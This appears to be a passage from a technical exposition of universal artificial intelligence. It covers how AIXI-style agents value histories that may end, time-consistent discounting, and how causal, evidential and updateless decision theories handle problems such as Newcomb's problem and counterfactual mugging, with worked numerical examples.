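Leike and Hutter compare two definitions of value for an agent with no last step. Let γ_k be the discount on the reward at step k. From the empty history, and without dividing by the sum of the discounts, the iterative value of a policy is

lim_{m→∞} Σ_{e_1 … e_m} (γ_1 r_1 + … + γ_m r_m) ν(e_1 … e_m ‖ a_1 … a_m)

and its recursive value is

Σ_{k=1}^{∞} Σ_{e_1 … e_k} γ_k r_k ν(e_1 … e_k ‖ a_1 … a_k)

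The iterative value multiplies the total reward by the probability of receiving all m percepts. As m grows, every history that ends drops out of the sum, along with the rewards the agent received on it. The recursive value multiplies the reward at step k by the probability of the first k percepts only, so that reward counts no matter what happens afterwards. It is called recursive because the value of a history equals the expected sum of the next reward and the value of the longer history that results.

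If the environment never stops, the two definitions give the same number. If it can stop, they may recommend different actions. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent chooses between two actions at the first step:

- α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends.
- β gives a small reward ε, and the environment continues for ever with rewards of 0.

Take γ_1 = 1 and ε = 0.01. The recursive value is 1 for α and 0.01 for β, so an agent using it takes α. The iterative value of α is 1 at m = 1. At m = 2, no pair of percepts can follow α, so every probability in the sum is zero and the value is 0. The same holds for every larger m, so the limit is 0. The iterative value of β is 0.01 for every m, so an agent using this value takes β.

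The agent gives up 99% of the reward it could have had, and this proportion approaches 100% as ε shrinks towards 0. Expected reward is the sum of each reward times the probability of receiving it, and an agent that takes α receives 1 with certainty. The iterative value leaves out that reward because of a later event, so an agent that maximises iterative value does not maximise expected reward.

Leike and Hutter describe the iterative value as conditioning on surviving for ever, which is slightly imprecise. Suppose that α ended the environment with probability 0.3 and otherwise led to rewards of 1 for ever. The iterative value of α would be 0.7. Conditioning on survival would divide this by the survival probability, 0.7, to give 1, so an agent that truly conditioned on survival would ignore the risk. The iterative agent instead treats ending as if it cancelled all the reward earned before.

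Hutter used the iterative definition in his 2005 book because it follows naturally from game-playing programs. A chess program searches lines of play to a certain depth and scores the final positions. Expectimax does the same but takes averages in place of the opponent's moves. Letting the depth grow without limit gives the iterative value. This causes trouble only when some lines end before the chosen depth, as they do in a semimeasure.

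AIXI's formula for a fixed lifetime m has the same flaw, because only programs that output all m percepts contribute to it. An agent with a lifetime of one step would take α, but one with a lifetime of two steps would take β, even though the second step offers no reward either way.

Leike and Hutter decline to debate whether an environment can really end. They prefer the recursive value mainly because it makes a nearly optimal policy easier to approximate by computation, as a later section explains.

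### Missing probability as death

The recursive value implicitly assigns 0 to the time after a history ends. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the end of a history as the agent's death, since an agent that receives no percept cannot act again. They construct a second environment that never stops by assigning any probability missing from the original to a "death percept" with reward 0, which then repeats forever. Each policy's recursive value is the same in both environments.

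Because rewards count as zero after the environment ends, the agent's behaviour depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. For example, an agent that knows its environment might choose between receiving 0.5 at every step and pressing a button that ends the environment at once. If the discounts sum to 1, continuing is worth 0.5 and the button is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes continuing worth −0.5 but leaves the button at 0, so the agent presses it. In an environment that never stops, the same subtraction would lower the value of every policy equally and leave the agent's choice unchanged. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with a known environment avoids certain death if all rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are all negative. A designer can prevent the reversal by including an explicit death state and choosing its reward.

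An agent that has to learn its environment has a different problem, because it never observes its own death. Suppose the true environment ends with probability 0.1 at every step, and a second candidate is identical except that it never ends. The agent starts by giving them equal weight. Each step it survives multiplies the weight of the true environment by 0.9 relative to the other. After 50 steps the ratio is 0.9^50, about 1 to 194, so the agent is almost sure that its environment never ends, even though it had only a 0.5% chance of surviving that long.

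Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the history it experiences, even in an environment that is dangerous throughout. It may still believe that other actions are deadly. For example, if jumping off a cliff means certain death and AIXI never jumps, its survival gives it no evidence about whether jumping is deadly.

### Missing probability as ignorance

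A program that stops may have run out of predictions without implying that the world stops. On this reading, the missing 1/3 in the lever example means that C makes no prediction about the second reward, even though the agent will receive that reward.

In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about his paper with Hutter, Wyeth writes that he does not think interpreting missing probability as death has been sufficiently justified. A program can stop for reasons unrelated to any danger to the agent. Conversely, if somebody smashed a robot's camera and motors, a program could describe the result by returning black images forever, with no missing probability.

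If the missing probability stands for ignorance, a semimeasure describes a whole set of probability distributions. Each distribution in the set shares out the missing probability in some way among the possible continuations of the history at which it went missing. To compare policies, the agent then needs a rule for turning many expected values into one. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

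∫_0^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the utility is at least b, and the integral adds up this probability over all levels b.

Suppose an action leads to a utility of either 5 or 2. The agent's model assigns probability 0.5 to the 5 and 0.3 to the 2, leaving 0.2 unassigned. One of the two outcomes must occur, so the utility is certain to be at least b for every b up to 2, and this part of the integral contributes 2 × 1 = 2. For b between 2 and 5, only the better outcome gives a utility of at least b. Its probability is 0.5, so this part contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The total is 3.5.

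Giving all the missing probability to the worse outcome yields the same number, 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5. More generally, for the semimeasures in the paper and bounded utilities, the Choquet integral is the lowest expected utility of any distribution in the set, so an agent that maximises it chooses the policy with the best worst case.

An agent that treated the missing 0.2 as the probability of death, with a utility of 0, would calculate 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.1. It would accept a guaranteed utility of 3.3 instead, while the Choquet agent would refuse. If the worse outcome had a utility of 0 rather than 2, both agents would calculate 2.5.

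This agreement is the basis of one of the paper's main results. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the recursive value equals the Choquet integral of the discounted reward total. The worst continuation of an interrupted history is then rewards of 0 forever, which add nothing to what the agent has already earned. The Choquet agent therefore takes α in the α/β example.

### Utilities for whole histories

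The same tools let Wyeth and Hutter give AIXI goals other than reward. A utility function assigns a number to each complete history. For example, it might assign 2^(−t) to a history in which the agent first sees a lit lamp at step t, and 0 if it never sees one. The environment then only needs to return observations.

The death reading requires a utility for every finite history as well as every infinite one, and the value of a policy is its expected utility over both. A designer who wants the lamp lit can assign any utility to a history that ends with the lamp unlit. Under the ignorance reading with the Choquet integral, the designer does not choose this utility, because an unfinished history gets the lowest utility among its possible continuations. For the lamp, this is 0 if the agent has not yet seen it lit.

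Every Choquet value is therefore also an expected utility under the death reading, for a particular choice of utilities for unfinished histories. But not every expected utility under the death reading is a Choquet value. If every reward is negative and death is worth 0 from then on, ending is better than any continuation, so no worst case over continuations can equal the value of ending.

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. The agent should press eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. Discounted rewards and the lamp both meet this condition. They also show that the Choquet form keeps some of the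 recursive value's computability properties, which can be lost if the utilities of finite histories are chosen arbitrarily.

### Four values for one policy

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment ends before the reward arrives. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 under every definition, because that history never ends. The value of always choosing action 2 depends on what one does with the missing probability:

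| Treatment | What happens to the missing probability | Value of always choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative value | Cancels all earlier rewards | 0 |
| Recursive value | Counts as reward 0 from then on | 2/3 |
| Choquet integral | Counts as the lowest possible reward, 1, from then on | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | Goes to the percepts that the environment does predict | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the recursive value and note that the Choquet integral is higher. The Choquet integral is exactly 4/3. The agent gets at least 1 at every step whatever happens, which is worth 1 in total after discounting. At step t it also gets an extra 1 with probability 2^(−t), and the discounted extras add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

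So the supposedly pessimistic agent takes a risk that the recursive agent avoids. Its worst case is a reward of 1, because the list of possible percepts includes no lower reward. If the designer added 0 to that list, even though the environment never gave it, the Choquet value would fall to 2/3 and the agent would switch to action 1. The Choquet version of the ignorance reading therefore depends on the lowest reward the designer allows for, while the death reading depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. The Choquet version has the advantage that adding a constant to every possible reward raises every policy's Choquet value by the same amount, so it cannot turn an agent that avoids an ending into one that seeks it.

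Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that reading the gap as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest that one might instead look for a principled form of normalisation. Solomonoff's version divides each percept's probability by the sum over all percepts, so that the probabilities add up to one. In the perilous environment, this removes the danger from the agent's predictions altogether, which is sensible if the program had merely run out of predictions but disastrous if it was right that the environment could stop responding.

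Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, bounds how far errors in a learned approximation of AIXI's mixture can distort an agent's decisions. The bounds assume probabilities that sum to one, and Suwandi notes that extending them to semimeasures would require choosing between the death and ignorance readings.

Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment never stops, the mixture's missing probability tends to zero along the agent's actual history, so the choice of how to treat it matters less and less for actions the agent keeps taking. The missing probability can stay large for an untried action. Suppose an agent that looks one step ahead has a familiar lever that gives a reward of 0.5. For a new lever, its mixture assigns probability 0.4 to a reward of 1 and 0.2 to a reward of 0, leaving 0.4 missing. The new lever has value 0.4 under both the recursive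 value and the Choquet integral, so the agent never tries it. With normalisation, its value is 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67, and the agent pulls it.

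## Does choosing a policy at the start agree with choosing one action at a time?

With the three programs, we could choose a policy by working backwards from the last step and picking an action at each history, or by giving each policy a total score and comparing the totals. Both methods selected the policy worth 2.5, and Hutter proved that they always agree when the agent has a fixed lifetime. If the agent's horizon moves forward as it ages, they can disagree, and an agent that picks what looks like the best action at every step may earn no reward.

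### Hutter's two forms

In what Hutter calls the functional form, the agent chooses once, before its first action. It picks the policy with the highest value at the empty history and follows it for life:

π* = the policy π that maximises V_ν^π(empty history)

In the recursive form, the agent picks only its next action. It uses V*(h), the most it can still expect to earn from history h:

V*(h) = max_a Σ_e ν(e | h a) (r + V*(h a e))

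Here r is the reward in e, and V*(h) = 0 once h has m steps, because rewards after the lifetime don't count. At h the agent takes the action that attains the maximum. Substituting the formula into itself until step m gives the expectimax calculation.

The functional form starts with a weight for each deterministic program, and the recursive form starts with a probability for each percept. The program weights determine these probabilities, as they do in AIXI's formula. Hutter finds the functional form better for general arguments, including the construction of AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time. He uses the recursive form to work out examples.

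### The equivalence theorem

According to the theorem, the two forms give the same actions. In his 2000 paper, Hutter wrote out the proof only for the second action of an agent with a lifetime of three steps, because the notation for the general case is messy. Backward induction proves the theorem for every finite lifetime.

The claim is that no policy can expect to earn more than V*(h) from history h, and that an agent using the recursive form earns exactly that. After step m there is nothing left to earn, so the claim holds there. Now suppose it holds for all histories one step longer than h. A policy π that takes action a at h can expect to earn

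Σ_e ν(e | h a) (r + V_ν^π(h a e))

The value V_ν^π(h a e) depends only on the actions π chooses for histories that begin with h a e. Changing these actions doesn't affect the policy's value after any other percept, or the probabilities ν(e | h a). A single policy can therefore achieve the highest possible value after every percept, which by assumption is V*(h a e). The highest value the agent can get by taking action a is then Σ_e ν(e | h a) (r + V*(h a e)), and the maximum of this over all actions is V*(h). At the empty history, this means the recursive form's policy has the highest total value, as the functional form requires.

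Hutter's proof expresses the same step as an exchange of a maximum and a sum. If f is a function that gives an action for each percept, then

max_f Σ_e g(e, f(e)) = Σ_e max_a g(e, a)

Action sequences gave only an inequality, because a sequence fixes the next action whatever the percept is. In the three-program example, after a first pull of L, there are four functions from the first reward to the second action. The best, "L after a 1, R after a 0", is worth 1.75, and the others are worth 1.5, 1.5 and 1.25. Choosing the better lever separately after each reward also gives 1.75.

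The agent therefore doesn't need to search a list of all policies. With two actions, two percepts and ten steps, there are 2^1023 policies that behave differently but only 349,525 histories at which to choose an action.

The two forms can still differ at histories the best policy never reaches. In the three-program example, the best policy starts with L, so its entries for histories that start with R don't affect its total value. The functional form accepts any entries there, while the recursive form gives the best action for each history. This difference would matter if a fault made the agent pull R. When actions tie, the two forms also need the same tie-breaking rule to agree.

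If the environment can stop responding, the value in this proof is the recursive value from the previous section, not the iterative one.

The agent must also be free to choose its action at each history separately. The memoryless agent that earned a reward of 1 only if its two actions differed lacked this freedom. Hutter suggests that one could also pick the best policy from a small class of quickly computable ones. In such a class, the policies that take the best action at one history may all take a bad action at another, so one would generally have to compare whole policies.

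### The agent that waits for ever

Hutter points out that the agent's lifetime is often unknown, because how long people run a machine depends on how well it performs. A simple substitute for the lifetime is a sliding horizon, where the agent always maximises its reward over the next H steps, including the current one. Chess programs do something similar when they search to a fixed depth.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, show how badly this can go. In their example, an agent can collect a reward once. Collecting at step t pays t/(t+1) and ends the game, while waiting pays 0. The agent knows all this and looks two steps ahead:

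| Current step | Reward for collecting now | Reward for collecting at the next step | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | Collect at step 2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | Collect at step 3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | Collect at step 4 |

Collecting at the next step always gives more reward than collecting now, so the agent waits forever and gets none, even though it always planned to collect.

The two ways of choosing now disagree. If the agent chose a policy at step 1 and kept to it, it would collect at step 2 and earn 2/3. The backward induction fails because the agent counts rewards only up to step 2 when it plans at step 1, but up to step 3 when it acts at step 2. At step 2 it therefore maximises a different value from the one used in the earlier plan.

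A longer horizon doesn't help. With H = 1,000, the agent always plans to collect 999 steps later and therefore never does. With H = 1, it collects 1/2 immediately, so the agent with the shortest horizon does best.

The agent is inconsistent because it changes its plan even though it has learned nothing new. Changing course after an unexpected percept is different, because a policy already specifies what to do after that percept. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) attributes this kind of inconsistency to bad planning, since the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

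### Which discounts are consistent?

Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter call the discounting time consistent if, in every environment, the same policies are optimal whichever step's weights the agent uses. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d(k, t) = α_k d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

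The agent may rescale all its weights as it gets older, but the ratio between the weights of any two future steps must stay the same. Dividing by the sum of the remaining discounts, as Leike and Hutter do, is a rescaling of this kind.

Rescaling the weights does not change the agent's preferences, because it multiplies every policy's value by the same positive number. But if the ratio between two weights changes over time, there is a choice on which the agent changes its mind. For example, hyperbolic discounting, which economists use to describe human behaviour, can give a reward t − k steps away the weight 1/(1 + t − k). Suppose the agent can have 0.7 at step 10 or 1 at step 11. At step 1, these are worth 0.7/10 = 0.07 and 1/11 ≈ 0.09, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. At step 10, they are worth 0.7 and 0.5, so it takes the smaller one.

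People do this too. Lattimore and Hutter cite a finding that many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks.

The common types of discounting compare as follows:

| Discounting | Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Consistent? | Behaviour in the waiting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step m, then 0 | Yes | Collects at step m |
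| Geometric | γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1 | Yes | Collects at step 3 if γ = 0.9 |
| Power | t^(−β), with β > 1 | Yes | Collects at step 1 if β = 2 |
| None | 1 | Yes | Has no best policy |
| Sliding horizon | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | No | Never collects if H is 2 or more |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), with κ > 0 | No | Collects at step 1 if κ = 1 |

Without discounting, the agent's preferences never change, but whenever it plans to collect its reward, it could do better by waiting one more step. Lattimore and Hutter therefore omit discounting only in environments where expected future reward shrinks towards zero.

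Hutter gives another example of the trouble with unlimited lifetimes. An agent earns l days of holiday by working √l days in a row, and gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday. If it lives for 110 days, it should work for 10 and then take 100 off. The longer its lifetime, the longer it should work first, so in the limit it works forever and gets no reward.

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, distinguished between discounting by how far away a day is and discounting by its calendar date. He might value champagne on 26 September because that day is near or because it is his birthday. Only the first reason can grow stronger as the day approaches. He showed that discounting by distance alone is consistent only if it is geometric, meaning that each year of delay reduces the weight by the same factor. Otherwise, the ratio between the weights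 of two neighbouring years would change as they approached, which would break the rule about ratios.

With geometric discounting, the agent looks equally far ahead throughout its life. At γ = 0.95, about half the weight on future rewards is always on the next 14 steps. With weights of roughly 1/t², an agent at step k has about half of that weight on the next k steps. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006), Hutter finds this growing horizon appealing because people aged k rarely seem to plan more than k years ahead. Raising γ as the agent ages would also make it more far-sighted, but would change the ratios between the weights of future steps, making the agent inconsistent.

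A growing horizon also makes it harder to learn. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask whether a single policy can become optimal on average in the long run in every deterministic computable environment. Such a policy exists with geometric discounting, though no program can compute it. No such policy exists with weights of 1/(t(t+1)), because the agent would have to keep exploring for stretches as long as its age and would lose too much reward. Kim and Lee extend their results on AIQI to consistent discounts that shrink faster than geometric ones, a condition that excludes power discounting.

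### When inconsistency costs little

Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss from inconsistent discounting by adding up how much the agent's weights change from each step to the next. They measure the loss using the agent's weights at step 1. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can compute only 50 steps ahead. Its discounting is inconsistent because its horizon takes in one new reward at each step. But the new reward has very little weight, so the bound on the loss is about 0.05, out of a possible total of about 9. Rounding errors in the weights also cause little loss.

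In the waiting game with H = 2, each new reward enters the horizon at full weight. The bound is then 2, which is more reward than the game can give, so it guarantees nothing. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games have rewards like these.

### An agent that foresees its change of mind

An agent that knows it will change its mind can bind itself in advance. Strotz quotes Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. In the waiting game, an agent that could commit at step 1 to collecting at step 2 would earn 2/3.

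An agent that can't commit to a plan in advance can limit itself to plans that it will actually carry out. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player with its own weights. In one of their examples, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and get nothing afterwards, or it can take 1 and then choose at step 2 between a reward of 3 and a reward of 1 followed by 3.

At step 1 the agent gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. Taking the 4 is worth 8, taking rewards of 1 and then 3 is worth 5, and taking 1, 1 and then 3 is worth 9, so the agent prefers the last plan. But at step 2 it will give steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1, so it will prefer an immediate 3, worth 9, to a 1 followed by a 3, worth 6. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 at step 1, because 8 is more than the 5 it would otherwise end up with.

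This method leads to an equilibrium, a policy from which the agent would not gain by departing at any single step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is always at least one. In the waiting game with H = 2, there are exactly two:

- Collect at odd steps and wait at even ones, which earns 1/2.
- Collect at even steps and wait at odd ones, which earns 2/3.

At a step where the policy is to collect, waiting would earn nothing within the horizon, because the policy is to wait at the next step. At a step where the policy is to wait, the agent will collect a larger reward at the next step. The agent therefore avoids waiting for ever by anticipating its later choices. The agent at step 1 would prefer the second equilibrium, but the definition of an equilibrium doesn't specify how the agent's later selves would come to choose it. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use consistent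 discounting. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* uses the same game-theoretic approach for agents whose γ changes over time.

### An environment that reads only actions

Besides consistent discounting, the equivalence theorem assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. The proof used this assumption when it treated ν(e | h a) as independent of what the policy would do at other histories. Everitt and colleagues call such a model dualistic, meaning that the agent is separate from the environment and affects it only through its actions. They consider this accurate for a chess program, but often wrong for an agent that is part of the world it acts in. For example, somebody might predict such an agent's behaviour from its source code.

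If the environment had access to the policy, the reward at one history might depend on the action the policy assigns to another. Improving the action at one history could then lower the reward at another, so choosing the best action at each history separately might no longer give the best policy.

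## What changes when the environment responds to the policy itself?

If an environment has access to the agent's policy, the best policy may include an action that looks like a pure loss when the agent takes it. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example. Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on tails.

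Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for a policy of refusing. Once you have seen tails, paying only loses you $100. A contract with a third party, signed before the toss, that fined you $1,000 for refusing would make paying the better choice even after tails, but in Nesov's story you first hear of the game after the coin has landed.

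The equivalence theorem fails here, because refusing after tails saves $100 there but loses $10,000 after heads.

### The dualistic assumption

AIXI's environments cannot describe this game, because they respond only to the history and the current action. If the coin lands heads, two policies that differ only in what they do after tails have the same history and take the same action, but only one gets $10,000. The environment would need the policy as a further input. AIXI can give weight to a program that always pays on heads and to another that never does, but neither program makes the payment depend on what AIXI would do after tails, so AIXI would refuse.

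The dualistic assumption also excludes exact copies of the agent. Two machines running the same program in the same situation choose the same action, but AIXI treats a copy's choice as independent of its own current decision.

Damage to the agent's hardware is a different problem, because the action the agent carries out may not be the one it chose. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to somebody playing a video game who does not expect the game to change him. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, because each time it would plan to behave properly.

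Wyeth finds an older example from Nate Soares less convincing. In it, a box of prizes destroys itself if the agent's computer gets too hot from thinking. An approximation of AIXI that controlled its own computations could learn from experience which ones are followed by heat. So a dualistic agent can handle some problems that involve its own hardware.

### Two ways to expect an outcome

Philosophers have two main theories for choosing when an action is correlated with something it does not cause. Let s be a hidden state of the world. Evidential decision theory updates the probability of s on the action under consideration, and causal decision theory does not:

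evidential: P(e | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) P(e | s, a)

causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) P(e | s, a)

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention, which is how Ortega's agent treats its own actions.

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has filled the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the box starts out equally likely to be full or empty. The two theories then value the actions as follows:

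| Action | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The causal argument for taking both boxes does not depend on the predictor's accuracy, because taking both gives $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. The evidential argument favours taking one box once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues infer that similar problems are fairly common, since employers judge whether staff are trustworthy and partners judge whether each other is faithful, often with better than random accuracy. They also cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

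The toxoplasmosis problem is a difficult case for evidential decision theory. A parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. Half the population has it. Infected people pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Petting has utility 1 and the illness has utility −10. An evidential agent puts the probability of infection at 0.8 if it pets the kitten and 0.2 if it doesn't, so it values petting at −7 and not petting at −2. A causal agent keeps the probability at 0.5 either way, so it values petting at −4 and not petting at −5. Most people side with the causal agent, because petting the kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection.

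### From one choice to many

Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to agents that act repeatedly. Their agent has a fixed lifetime and a model μ that assigns probabilities to the hidden state, the percepts and the agent's own actions:

μ(s, a_1 e_1 … a_t e_t) = μ(s) × μ(a_1 | s) μ(e_1 | s, a_1) × … × μ(a_t | s, h) μ(e_t | s, h a_t)

Every action must have a positive probability, because conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined.

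An evidential agent can now condition the next percept on its next action alone, which gives action-evidential decision theory. It can also condition on everything it would do until the end of its life, including in situations that may never arise, which gives policy-evidential decision theory. Everitt and colleagues describe this as the difference between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am".

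Causal decision theory does not split in this way. When a causal agent considers setting all its future actions, the factors μ(a_i | s, …) drop out of the model. The probability of the next percept is then

Σ_s μ(s | h) μ(e_t | s, h a_t) × (the sum of the probabilities of all later percepts)

For a causal agent, the last sum is 1 for every hidden state, so the later actions make no difference. They cannot cause an earlier percept, and the agent does not treat them as evidence about it. For an evidential agent, the action factors remain and differ between hidden states, so planned actions can change the probability of s.

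All three agents do treat their past actions as evidence about s, which AIXI never does.

For the causal and action-evidential agents, the next percept's probability still depends only on the history and the next action, so each effectively has an ordinary environment and backward induction works as before. Only for the policy-evidential agent does this probability also depend on the rest of the policy.

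### The doctor and the kitten

In the sequential toxoplasmosis problem, the patient first decides whether to see a doctor, who removes the parasite for a fee of 4. The model gives each choice probability 1/2 whether or not the patient is infected, so the choice is not evidence of infection. If the patient does not see the doctor, a healthy patient always meets a kitten, and an infected one meets a kitten with probability 0.2. The petting probabilities and the utilities are the same as before.

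A patient who skips the doctor is in one of three situations:

| Situation | Probability | Probability of not petting |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, no kitten | 0.4 | (no kitten) |
| Infected, kitten | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Healthy, kitten | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone. After a patient has met a kitten and not petted it, the probability of infection is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.4) = 1/21, so the expected loss at that point is 10/21.

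The action-evidential agent doesn't count this as evidence until it meets the kitten. It values skipping the doctor at 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3. Seeing the doctor reduces its utility by only 4, so it sees the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent already conditions on the fact that it would not pet a kitten. This lowers its probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten from 0.4 to 10/31. Skipping the doctor is now worth 10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) ≈ −3.5, so the agent stays at home.

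A causal agent would pet the kitten. After meeting the kitten, the agent has a 1/6 probability of infection, so the encounter is worth 1 − 10/6 = −2/3. Skipping the doctor is worth −4 + 0.6 × (−2/3) = −4.4, so this agent sees the doctor too.

The policy-evidential result depends on the model's odd requirement that every patient choose "yes" or "no" at the second step, even those who meet no kitten, for whom the choice has no effect. Each answer has probability 1/2, so conditioning on a policy that chooses "no" halves the weight of these patients, all of whom are infected. If they had no second choice, their weight would stay at 0.4 and skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, so the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor.

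Everitt and colleagues consider a related worry, that such an agent might make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. They answer that the agent would usually not carry out the plan once it was raining, and their definition allows only plans that the agent will carry out. This answer does not cover plans to take actions that make no difference, because the agent has no reason to abandon such a plan.

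### Which decisions win?

Two more variants test the theories on Newcomb's problem. In the first, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In the second, it can look into the opaque box before choosing. The agents decide as follows:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Two boxes |
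| Newcomb with contract | Don't sign, one box | Don't sign, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, two boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

The causal agent buys the contract because doing so changes the prediction. It ends up with $700,000, while the evidential agents take one box without a contract and expect $990,000.

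The evidential agents handle the option to look in the box badly, although looking is free. Before looking, the policy-evidential agent values the policy "look, then take one box whatever is inside" at $990,000. But after seeing the million, it would take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. It avoids looking because it cannot rely on itself to follow the policy.

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether it gets the most utility. They accept neither the causal theory, which fails by this standard in the Newcomb problems, nor the evidential theories, which fail in the toxoplasmosis problems.

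The standard for judging such choices is disputed. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. He holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000 and most who take one box leave with a million. On this view, the one-boxers are richer because the predictor gave them better options, not because they chose well.

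Evidential theorists can reply that a patient who notices how much he wants to pet the kitten already has the evidence about his infection, and that petting it may add nothing. If so, the probabilities in the example leave out what the patient knows about his own desire.

The causal theory's recommendations depend on which uncertainties the modeller assigns to the hidden state and which to chance, a technical weakness that the evidential theories avoid. Everitt and colleagues show that one can merge all the hidden states into one without changing the observable probabilities. Both evidential agents then behave as before, but the causal agent starts to behave like the action-evidential one. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainties belong to the hidden state and which to chance.

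### Choosing the whole policy from the prior

Updateless decision theory recommends paying Omega. The agent finds the policy that is best according to the beliefs it held before any observation, then takes the action that policy assigns to the observation it has received.

Wei Dai proposed a first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent knows its own source code and receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. For each output it might give, it considers what would logically follow if its code gave that output everywhere it runs on X. Dai assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall strategy. He corrected this in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010) after finding an apparent counterexample, in which two identical agents receive different inputs and must give different outputs.

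Suppose one copy of an agent sees "1", the other sees "2", and both earn 10 if one says A and the other says B. The copy that sees "1" cannot tell which answer is better without knowing what the other copy will say. If it reasons that identical agents give the same answer, it expects 0 from either answer. Dai's corrected agent ignores its input while comparing complete mappings from inputs to outputs. The mapping "A after 1, B after 2" earns 10, and so does "B after 1, A after 2". If both copies break the tie in the same way, they choose the same mapping and earn 10.

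McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula. For each mapping f, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E)

Here U(E) is the utility of an outcome E, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to E if it implements the mapping f. The agent finds the best mapping f* and returns f*(X) when it receives the input X. Hutter's functional form also chooses a whole policy at the start, but M lets an outcome depend on any entry of the mapping, including entries for inputs the agent never receives.

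The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both causal and evidential agents refuse to pay Omega once it asks, though they would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand. This gives them a reason to modify themselves in advance, which can be risky. An updateless agent already acts in the way it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In a version of Newcomb's problem that lets the agent look inside the boxes before choosing, it could look and still take only one.

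The obvious objection to paying is that after tails the agent knows it will get nothing for its $100, because the $10,000 was available only if the coin landed heads. An updateless agent accepts this and pays anyway, because it compares policies rather than the actions left to it after tails. The main disagreement is over whether policies are the right thing to compare.

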